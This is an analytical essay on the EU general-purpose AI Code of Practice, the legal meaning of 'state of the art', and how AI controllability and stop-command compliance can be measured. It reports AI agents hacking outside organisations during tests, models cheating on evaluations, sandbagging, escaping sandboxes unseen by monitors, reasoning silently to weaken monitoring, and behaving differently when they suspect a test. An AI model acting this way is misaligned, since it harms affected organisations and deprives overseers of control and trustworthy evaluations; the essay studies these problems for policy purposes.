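The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI set out in July 2026 how its safety and security work aligns with the Code.

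xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign at all. Its argument, according to CADE Project's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*, was that the rules stifle innovation. It had still not signed a year later, when Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reviewed the list. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on it either.

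Article 55 still applies to companies that refuse to sign the Code. The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code, while other providers have to demonstrate compliance in their own way. GovAI notes that the Code also informs how the Commission judges those alternatives. If the Code contained a threshold for shutdown, it would therefore put some pressure on Meta too.

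However, a company that expected to fail a new shutdown test could refuse to sign the updated Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories may withdraw at any time, and the Commission has to invite them to sign again whenever the text changes. This gives signatories some bargaining power over the Code's content, much as a large minority can block an ISO standard.

### The Code in practice

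On 2 February 2026 the AI Office announced a Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs, to help signatories apply the Code consistently, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Taskforce cannot rewrite the Code, but the AI Office can use its meetings to narrow the range of acceptable readings. It did so at the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, by explaining that post-release monitoring can include analysis of how people use a model and that this analysis can feed into the risk assessment. For the account-opening model, this could mean checking records of long tasks for runs that continued after a stop command.

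The Office also said that signatories may use "marginal risk" clauses, which let a developer relax its safeguards because a competitor's model already poses a similar danger, only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. The Code does not mention these clauses, so the Office was limiting a freedom that developers had written into their own frameworks. It could perhaps do the same for loss-of-control tiers, for example by stating that a tier with no shutdown test is not "appropriate".

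The European Commission's detailed guidance has so far concerned organisation more than model behaviour. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, is a legal analysis of the Code's rules on who inside a company is responsible for risk, with a detailed checklist for providers. A comparable checklist for shutdown tests would be a modest step towards a standard. The AI Office has to review the Code at least every two years, so a revision could come in 2027.

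The Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can request that a provider withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. WSGR Data Advisor reports that the Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if these fail. According to Soares, the Office has 145 people, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team.

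The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. The subject was already in the news. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

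The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that one set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions on Article 55. The Commission did not name the recipients at first. *KI-Angriffe* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later told the German news agency dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

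In November the Commission was seeking more detail from OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The same newsletter describes an open letter from three civil society groups, who want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims because the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves.

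According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the plans expect the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December 2026, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The incidents happened during testing, and the Act has exemptions for research, but Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

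In such a case the Commission could examine whether a company had considered that an agent might break out of a test, whether its evaluations were state of the art and whether it reported the incident on time. It would find it harder to argue that the company had too little control over its model, because the company set the acceptable level itself. The Commission would have to show that this level, or the reasoning behind it, was not "appropriate". If it succeeded, its decision would be the first official indication of how much control the AI Act requires over a frontier model.

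## "Best practice", "state of the art" and "state of the science"

The Code's glossary defines a measure as "appropriate" if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating a systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. A company accused of setting too loose a limit on loss of control could therefore defend itself by citing best practice, and the Commission would have to establish what best practice was.

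Samwald and colleagues define best practice as the methods that, at a given time, providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best for assessing and mitigating those risks. The state of the art goes beyond best practice and is the forefront of research, governance and technology. The state of the science, a phrase the final chapter does not use, covers what researchers currently know, what they dispute and what they cannot yet measure.

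Suppose every frontier developer tests its stop command on an agent that has just started a short task, which makes that test best practice. A university group then publishes a test that interrupts agents hours into a task, when they have nearly finished, and this is arguably the new state of the art. A review of the field reports that researchers disagree about whether either test predicts what agents do in ordinary use. That disagreement is part of the state of the science but not the state of the art, which covers only the best available methods.

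The Code requires evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates to be "at least state-of-the-art", but holds risk tiers, safety margins and safety mitigations to the looser standard of "appropriate". A developer could therefore run the most advanced test available and compare the result with a limit whose main justification is that competitors accept it. A recital narrows this gap by recognising that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. The developer's framework as a whole must also be state of the art. Neither provision does much to help a developer choose a limit.

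### The same words in standards and in the AI Act

Standards bodies are slower to call something "state of the art". ISO/IEC Guide 2, the general vocabulary of standardisation, defines the term as a developed stage of technical capability at a given time, based on the "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". The university's test would not qualify in the month it was published, because other laboratories would first have to repeat it and engineers would need some experience of using it.

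Guide 2 also defines an "acknowledged rule of technology" as a provision that a majority of representative experts acknowledge as reflecting the state of the art. It presumes that a document written by consensus, with the interested parties involved, has this status when it is approved. In effect, a committee settles what the state of the art is by finishing its standard. But a committee has little to write down while the findings are still unsettled. The Code's drafters could require the forefront of research on stopping an agent without knowing what it contained. SC 42 and JTC 21 do not really have that option.

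The AI Act uses "state of the art" in two ways and defines neither. Under Article 8, high-risk systems must meet their requirements taking into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The words "generally acknowledged" bring this close to the Guide 2 definition, since a method that only its inventors accept is not generally acknowledged. Article 55, which covers models with systemic risk, omits those words and requires evaluation by "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", as quoted in the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

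The two halves of that requirement are hard to satisfy together because the newest tests are usually not standardised. The first draft described the Code as a bridge until harmonised standards for these models arrived, and the next two drafts said only that it "may serve" as one.

### Three levels in German technology law

In August 1978, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the Atomic Energy Act was precise enough to govern the licensing of a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The Act required precautions in line with the "state of science and technology" without listing them. In its ruling, the Court distinguished three levels at which a law can refer to technical knowledge.

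| Level | Example | What an authority has to establish | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules of technology | Safety of equipment | The prevailing view among practitioners | Fairly easy to apply | The law lags behind technical progress |
| State of the art | Pollution from industrial plants | Which measures are necessary, suitable and feasible, even if practitioners have not generally accepted them | The law follows the front of technical development | Authorities and courts have to enter engineers' disputes |
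| State of science and technology | Nuclear power | Which precautions the latest scientific findings call for | The law keeps pace with science and is not limited to what engineers can currently build | Authorities have to judge scientific disputes, and may have to forbid the technology |

At the top level alone, the authority must refuse a licence if a scientifically necessary precaution cannot yet be built. The Court did not demand absolute safety, however. It held that citizens have to live with the residual risk once practical reason can exclude the harm. It also defended the open wording, arguing that fixing safety rules at one moment would hinder the protection of people's rights more than help it.

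The Code's "best practice" resembles the bottom level, but it depends on acceptance by a smaller group. A technology may have thousands of practitioners, including inspectors, insurers and academics. Under the Code, only acceptance by providers of the most advanced models counts, and these are the few companies it regulates.

The Code's "state of the art" is harder to place. It includes the forefront of research, which suggests the top level, but it does not have the same consequence. If nobody knew how to test whether a model would resist being shut down, a German nuclear authority applying its own rule would have to refuse a licence. Under the Code, the developer would have to use the best available test and then decide for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

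### "State of the science" and the Code's drafts

The phrase "state of the science" became common in AI policy in November 2023, when governments meeting at Bletchley Park agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired one of the Code's working groups, led the report. It became the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence without recommending particular policies.

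A review of this kind can report that knowledge is missing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that developers still understood little about how their models operate. It described an "evidence dilemma" in which decision-makers may choose badly if they act on thin evidence, or act too late if they wait for better evidence. As an example of a risk that emerged suddenly, it cited students using AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that evidence on how well risk management practices work in the real world "remains limited". A survey of the state of the art would list the best of those practices, and a reader might easily assume that they worked.

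The Code came close to including such admissions. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its wording changed a good deal during drafting. In the first draft, of November 2024, the rules on systemic risk called for "best-in-class" evaluations and included a question for readers about what the "gold standard" of scientific rigour should be. They did not mention the state of the science, although a passage on publishing safety reports referred to the "nascency of the science" of assessing and mitigating AI risks.

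Under the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, of December 2024, developers were to describe their mitigations for each risk tier in as much detail as possible "given the state of the science" and, where appropriate, to state that no mitigation yet existed. A proposed performance indicator set a target of 100 per cent of tiers having either a description or such a statement. A developer that did not know how to keep control of a model above a certain level of capability would have been expected to say so in its framework.

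The final chapter has neither the phrase nor this provision. Developers instead give a high-level description of the mitigations they would need at each tier, and describe the limitations of those already in place. A developer can still admit that it has no solution for a higher tier, but it can also avoid the admission by listing something as vague as "improved monitoring".

The second draft also defined the state of the art more fully. For evaluations, it meant methods that a majority of AI safety researchers would accept as "amongst the best indicators" of what a model can do, tends to do or causes. The definition excluded saturated benchmarks, on which models score too highly for the results to distinguish them, and any method the AI Office had listed as lacking rigour. For mitigations and frameworks, the draft used wording closer to Guide 2, basing the state of the art on the findings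 of "research, technology, and experience".

It is hard to establish what a majority of AI safety researchers accepts, since nobody keeps a register of them and the draft did not provide for a poll. But the draft did look beyond the providers for acceptance, and it gave the AI Office a way to rule out a bad test. The final glossary replaced all of this with the single sentence about the forefront.

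The second draft included performance indicators, suggesting that 80 per cent of the evaluations used for the highest risk tier should be state of the art, and that independent or repeated work should have reproduced half of them. It also proposed putting risk tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published that March, also dropped the performance indicators and told stakeholders not to expect them in the final text. The drafters said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. This mattered less for controllability than it might seem, because the indicators concerned how developers did their safety work, and none set a rate at which a model had to obey its operator.

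### The precautionary recital

The final chapter addresses gaps in scientific knowledge mainly in a recital on the precautionary principle, the idea that people may have to act against a possible serious harm before the science is settled. Samwald and colleagues say the principle is particularly important for systemic risks where "the lack or quality of scientific data" does not yet allow a complete assessment. Loss of control is very likely one of these risks.

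The recital's only practical conclusion is that developers should extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. If a developer's agents could work unattended for two hours last year and eight hours this year, the developer should consider what might go wrong with an agent that works for thirty. This is sensible and would catch some risks before there was any data on them.

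But the recital has no comparable instruction for the later decision about release. Suppose the developer has identified the risk and run its tests, but still cannot tell whether the agent would obey a stop command after thirty hours. A strong form of the precautionary principle would require the developer to withhold the agent until it could tell. The Code leaves that decision to the developer's own safety margin. Recitals also only guide interpretation of the commitments and do not add new ones.

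### Arguments for and against a moving reference

Lawyers call a phrase such as "state of the art" a dynamic reference, because its content changes while the text stays the same. Its advantage is that it does not go out of date. A stop test written into the Code in July 2025 would have been designed for the agents available then. With a dynamic reference, a better test published this month can change what developers have to do without anyone amending the Code.

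Under the Code, a developer must update its Model Report if it has reason to believe its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for instance because evaluation methods have materially improved. For its most capable models, it must normally send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, while the AI Office has to review the Code itself only every two years. The Code also recognises a method that achieves equal safety more efficiently as an advance in the state of the art, which encourages developers to look for such methods. A fixed rule would give them little reason to do so.

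The most serious objection is that even the best available method may be inadequate. "State of the art" ranks the available tests against each other, so the best of five poor tests would still qualify. This matters a great deal for loss of control, though hardly at all for brakes, because even an ordinary brake test measures stopping distance well. A developer that reports a state-of-the-art evaluation for loss of control may therefore reassure the public more than is justified.

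Another concern is the companies' influence. A practice counts as best practice when providers accept it, and the Code defines the state of the art relative to best practice. If all providers dropped an expensive test, the standard for best practice would fall. The forefront should stay where it was, since it includes research by anyone, but outside researchers often depend on the same companies for model access and computing power. However, these companies employ many of the people who know most about testing frontier models, so a definition that ignored them would be badly informed.

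Finally, it is unclear who decides which measures qualify as state of the art. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati et al., 2026) points out that neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to make that decision, how to settle competing claims or when new evidence should change what regulators expect. The AI Office can reject a developer's claim when it enforces the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice can review a fine, but only after the developer has chosen its measures. A developer that chooses a test in March may not find out whether it was state of the art until after an investigation the following year.

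The Code partly addresses this complaint. Under Measure 10.1, a developer must keep track of its reasons for relying on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative one, and give them to the AI Office on request. This makes it harder to invent a justification afterwards, and it lets the Office compare how different developers justify their tests. However, the developer does not have to publish its reasons, so competitors and outside researchers cannot challenge them. Nor does the developer learn the Office's own view through this measure.

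### A proposal for deciding what is state of the art

Eder and colleagues would fill this gap with a procedure. They argue from the glossary that if best practice is what providers accept, anything beyond it must get its authority from elsewhere, and they propose the wider community of scholars, civil society and independent experts. The 17 authors include Marta Ziosi, who was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code, but the memo is a proposal and does not bind the AI Office.

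Anyone could advance the state of the art under this proposal, including a provider, as long as the claim was well supported. The Future Society's summary of the same title (2026) gives peer review, independent reproduction and structured consultation of experts as ways to support one. A measure would then have to meet three criteria, which the memo derives from earlier EU law:

- **Availability:** providers can actually adopt the measure. Its inventor may keep some details back if publishing them would create a security risk or spoil the method.
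- **Proportionality:** the measure strikes the best balance between effectiveness and burden. Where risks are uncertain or high, precaution justifies a more demanding measure even at greater cost.
- **Verifiability:** people other than the provider can check the claim, which requires clear documentation and, for experiments, reproducible results.

The procedure would begin with monitoring for gaps, such as a new risk for which no good test exists. Anyone could then send the AI Office evidence about a measure that might fill the gap. The Office would assess the evidence, with help where necessary from the Scientific Panel of independent experts that advises on the Act, and announce any change. The Future Society also recommends guidance on how to judge effectiveness, secure ways to submit evidence, and a register of state-of-the-art measures with restricted access to sensitive details. The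 Signatory Taskforce can already pass such information to providers, but a register would also inform researchers and others outside the Taskforce.

This would settle who decides, and it would reduce the providers' influence by requiring outside validation. It would do less to address the possibility that no adequate method exists. The availability criterion rules out measures that are "purely aspirational", so the state of the art could not include a safeguard that nobody can yet build. Monitoring would at least record the gap, much as the second draft's admission would have done, but that would not by itself stop a release.

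The proposal would also cause some delay. Peer review and reproduction can take months, and a method that other laboratories have repeated and the Office has registered starts to resemble the "consolidated findings" of Guide 2. The delay is probably acceptable, because a developer needs to know before a release which tests will count. The Office could shorten it by registering promising methods provisionally.

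### Two providers, two tests

Suppose two providers release agents in the same month, and each claims that its loss-of-control evaluation is state of the art. Provider A interrupts its agent during 3,000 ordinary office tasks, and the agent halts within a minute in 2,994 of them, or 99.8 per cent. Provider B runs only 60 trials, but they are much harder. In each one, the agent is 12 hours into a task, has almost finished, and can edit the program that would shut it down. The agent does not interfere with the shutdown in any of the 60 trials.

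A has far more data. B saw no failures in 60 trials, so it can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its agent interferes less than about 5 per cent of the time. But B's test is closer to the situation that worries researchers, and A's agent never had a chance to prevent its own shutdown.

The glossary does not help much, because both tests may go beyond what other providers do. Both would probably have qualified under the second draft too, since it required a method only to be "amongst" the best. Under Guide 2, neither would qualify until others had repeated it and gained experience with it. A German authority working at the middle level of the Kalkar scheme would have to listen to both companies' engineers and decide which test was necessary.

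Under the current Code, each provider records its reasons and sends its results to the AI Office. If B then publishes its test, A has to consider whether the new method undermines its case for release. A can answer that 60 trials do little to undermine that case. The Office may disagree and ask A to explain, but the Code does not require the Office to rule on which test is better.

Under the procedure that Eder and colleagues propose, B could submit its test to the Office. B might want to keep the scenarios secret so that nobody trains a model on them, and the availability criterion would allow this if A could still obtain enough detail to run the test. The test would be expensive, because 300 trials of 12 hours each would take 3,600 hours of agent time, although A could run many of them in parallel. The Office might decide that the uncertainty about loss of control justified the expense.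 An outside laboratory would then repeat the test to verify B's results.

The Office might well conclude that the two tests measure different things. A's test measures how reliably an agent stops during ordinary work, and B's measures whether an agent interferes when stopping would mean failing the task and it could prevent the stop. The Office could register both, and every developer would know that it had to run both, though each would still choose its own pass mark.

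## What can and cannot yet be measured about control

Nobody could tell from the results of providers A and B which agent was easier to control, or whether a second laboratory would get the same figures. Answering these questions requires measurement consensus, which means agreement on what to measure, by what method and with how much error, so that two laboratories testing the same thing get results that agree within that error.

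If one track reports a stopping distance of 64 metres and another reports 67 for the same car, brake engineers can check the grip of both surfaces with the same reference tyre, compare the weather and the drivers, and decide whether the three-metre difference is larger than the test's usual error.

AI researchers do not have an agreed way to measure the behaviour of agents, as recent attempts to measure cheating show. An agent cheats when it gets a good score by breaking the rules of a task. Cheating differs from ignoring a stop command, but in both cases the agent puts a result ahead of what its operator wanted. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI models for safety and security, launched a public tracker of such failures on 1 December. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of its tests, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. IT Brew's *This AI safety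 org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the same model cheated 11 per cent of the time on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

The two organisations count somewhat different things. Gray Swan counts cases where a model exploits weaknesses in an objective or scoring rule, while CheatBench counts shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. Without an agreed definition and set of tasks, nobody can say how much of the gap between 4.1 and 11 per cent is error. The disagreement may be larger for other models. The model with the next-lowest rate on CheatBench, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39 per cent of the time, whereas Gray Swan found that five models from Anthropic and OpenAI all stayed below 10 per cent.

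### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Control depends on what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards work. Each needs its own tests, and capability tests are the most advanced.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had hardened the network and planted no route in, so the takeovers are better explained by capability than by luck. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists three caveats: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But better tools or a bigger budget might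 have improved the result.

When a model succeeds at a test task, the result shows that it can do the task under the stated conditions. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the tester may have given the model poor tools or too little time. The model may also have held back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, describes Anthropic's concern that a model might sandbag because a person told it to, or to reduce the monitoring it faces. It is therefore harder for a developer to show that a model *cannot* rent a server and run itself there than to show that it can.

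A model may also appear to complete a difficult task when it has exploited the task or its environment, as AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* points out. Results become less certain when models saturate a test. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* shows wide error bars in AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had exhausted the institute's set of cyber tasks.

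Testers often measure a safeguard by the effort it takes to defeat it. According to a UK government announcement of December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's experts needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. Every system they tested was still vulnerable. Hours of expert effort are a usable unit, but the result depends on who the experts are and what they already know. The result of NIST's hijacking experiment also depended on who devised the attacks.

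The more relevant safeguard for loss of control is a monitor, often a second AI model, that reviews an agent's actions and blocks those that would cause harm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says of many monitoring techniques that "their efficacy and limits are poorly understood". A companion post, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that several properties that monitors rely on are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

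Monitoring depends partly on models writing out their reasoning when a problem is hard, so that the monitor can read it. AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

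AISI also measured how often models could leave a simulated sandbox, an enclosure that limits what a model can reach, without the monitor raising an alarm. In the least protected version, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off succeeded in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. But the model refused to try in 64 per cent of all runs, and AISI left those runs out. If they count as runs without an escape, the rate falls to about 16 per cent, so two laboratories could report different rates from the same runs. The higher rate measures the barrier against a model that tries to escape, while the lower one also includes the model's reluctance to try, which might change with different instructions or further training.

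### What cheating rates can show

Propensity is the hardest of the three to measure because a tendency depends on circumstances. In one example of what testers can do, Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios for its tracker and found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, Claude Fable 5.2 4.1 per cent, Grok 4.7 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and lets others examine and reuse the results, although it also does private evaluations for AI developers.

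The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large to be due to chance, and both models faced the same scenarios, so the comparison is useful to a customer choosing between them for work that is hard to check. The gap between 0.8 and 4.1 per cent could be due to chance, depending on the number of runs. If 0.8 per cent meant one failure in 125 independent runs, for example, the 95 per cent confidence interval would extend to 4.4 per cent and include Fable 5.2's result.

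Even a precise rate would apply only to those 25 scenarios. A model that cheats in one tempting situation out of 25 may cheat far less often in ordinary office work, where hidden answers are rare, or more often on a task that runs for days. The rate also does not show how often a model will fail in other ways. On the tracker's test of resistance to hidden instructions, attacks on two of Google's newer models succeeded only 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time, although another Google model had the highest cheating rate. The tracker's 17 benchmarks cover subjects such as cybersecurity, data protection and bias, but Gray Swan's announcement does not mention one that tests whether a model stops on command.

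Measured rates of control failure can be inaccurate because the monitor that counts the failures makes errors. AISI tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models for cheating in cybersecurity tasks and found rates from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The article treats these rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that counted the cases may have missed some. If the monitor caught four cases in five, GPT-5.4's true rate would be nearly 18 per cent. Asking the models did not help much, because they described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of the cases.

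GPT-5.4's result came from 67 of 475 runs. Treating those runs as independent gives an interval of roughly 11 to 18 per cent. That range includes the rates for the other two OpenAI models, 11.4 and 12.6 per cent, so this evidence is not enough to rank the three.

### How many trials a claim needs

Failures to stop ought to be much rarer than this. A simple formula gives the number of failure-free trials needed to establish a given success rate, such as the 299 for 99 per cent. If an agent ignores a stop command with probability q, it obeys n independent commands in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures in n trials can reject, with 95 per cent confidence, any q for which this probability is below 5 per cent. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

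| Independent trials, no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate (95 per cent confidence) |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22 per cent |
| 60 | 4.9 per cent |
| 300 | 1.0 per cent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent |
| 300,000 | 0.001 per cent, or 1 in 100,000 |

A perfect run of 300 trials is consistent with an agent that ignores nearly 1% of stop commands, which would be nearly 1,000 a day if customers sent 100,000. Lowering that bound to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's simulated network lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 300 trials would cost about $50,000 and 300,000 would cost about $50 million. Most stop trials could be shorter and cheaper, but a test with only short tasks would leave out the long ones that worry researchers.

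The formula also assumes that trials are independent, which is often untrue in real tests. Testers tend to write a few scenarios and run each many times. If 300 trials consist of ten scenarios with 30 runs each, and the agent always behaves the same way within a scenario, the tester has only ten independent observations, and the bound rises from 1 to about 26 per cent. Real agents vary somewhat from run to run, so the right figure probably lies between the two. Writing new scenarios would help more than repeating old ones, but it takes more staff time.

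### When a model suspects a test

Running more trials does not improve a test's external validity, meaning how well its results hold in real use. The main threat to external validity is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the Code of Practice demands rigorous evaluations and that evaluation awareness complicates tests for loss of control.

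By June 2025, researchers had measured how well AI models can spot tests. They asked nine models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use, with half of the transcripts from each. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents, and human reviewers scored 0.996, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. The models also guessed "test" too often.

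An experiment that Anthropic reported in September 2025 gave some evidence that this awareness affects behaviour. Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent suspicion that it was being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model then misbehaved more in some cases, but still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Suspicion seemed to account for part, but not all, of the improvement over those models.

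Sonnet 4.5 had voiced its suspicion about 13 per cent of the time. In one of the tests in AISI's December 2026 report, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 per cent of runs. Considering the possibility is not the same as being sure, and it may not change behaviour. An office worker may wonder whether an odd email is a phishing drill and still report it as usual.

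Anthropic's own measure for the same model is 43 per cent, as cheema (2026) explains in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. This is the share of audit transcripts in which the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice it made. The two percentages measure different things, and neither measures whether that awareness made the choices better or worse. Cheema complains that Anthropic estimates neither the direction nor the size of the effect. Testers would like to find "evaluation invariance", meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested.

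If a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, far fewer trials may be useful. In a hypothetical example, an agent obeys all 300 stop commands but recognises 288 of the trials as tests. Only the other 12 trials are evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so the upper bound on its failure rate in those situations is 22 per cent instead of 1 per cent. At the same rate of recognition, the tester would need about 7,500 trials to bring the bound back to 1 per cent. More realistic tests would lower the bound with fewer trials. If the agent failed to recognise half of the original 300, the bound would be about 2 per cent.

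The tester would also have to know which 12 trials to count, and a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. According to Kumari, Anthropic concedes in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may be aware of evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. So the number of trials that should count could be lower than 12.

Models can behave worse in tests than in real use, so a developer cannot simply assume that test results are too favourable and add a safety margin. In an OpenAI study of November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test with how they behaved in similar situations in records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points.

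How the models interpreted the test seems to explain this result. They mentioned being in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of runs. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as an attack. The researchers caution that they matched tests to real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

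A stop test could easily have the same problem. An agent suddenly ordered to halt eight hours into a task might mistake the order for an attacker's instruction and carry on, although it would have obeyed its usual operator. The test would then understate controllability. Another agent might guess that it was being tested for obedience and stop at once, although in real use it would have found a reason to continue, so the test would overstate controllability. A safety margin can't correct for this if the tester doesn't know the direction of the error, which may be the case here.

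Comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute rates only if awareness of being tested affects the models equally. Earlier in 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6, but cautioned that it had tested few scenarios and that models may notice evaluations. If one of the two noticed more often, the true ratio could be higher or lower than two. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed on whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the tests.

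Records of real use avoid much of this problem. A widely used agent may receive 300,000 genuine stop commands within weeks, and its developer could count how many it obeyed. But those records exist only after release, and the developer has to decide before then whether the risk is acceptable. They also cover mostly ordinary tasks and few of the unusual conditions in which an agent is most likely to resist.

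OpenAI uses fixed tests, monitoring of real use, and audits in which AI agents search for misbehaviour. It wants to know how models behave "across far more situations than we can ever test", as quoted in РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*. The audits can find failures nobody had thought of, but they do not measure how often those failures happen in real use, because the results depend on the auditors' access and computing power.

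### When a model mistakes the real world for a test

Models can also make the opposite mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity evaluations from the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

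In the fourth case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke the machine it was supposed to attack and tried eight times, without success, to end the task. It then looked for other ways to finish, found a stranger's computer and broke into it. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that in only 1 per cent of its blocks of reasoning the model considered that the computer might belong to an unrelated party. When Anthropic later questioned the model, it answered 79 per cent of the time that the computer was a target built for the exercise, and 21 per cent of the time that it was a real computer but still part of the exercise.

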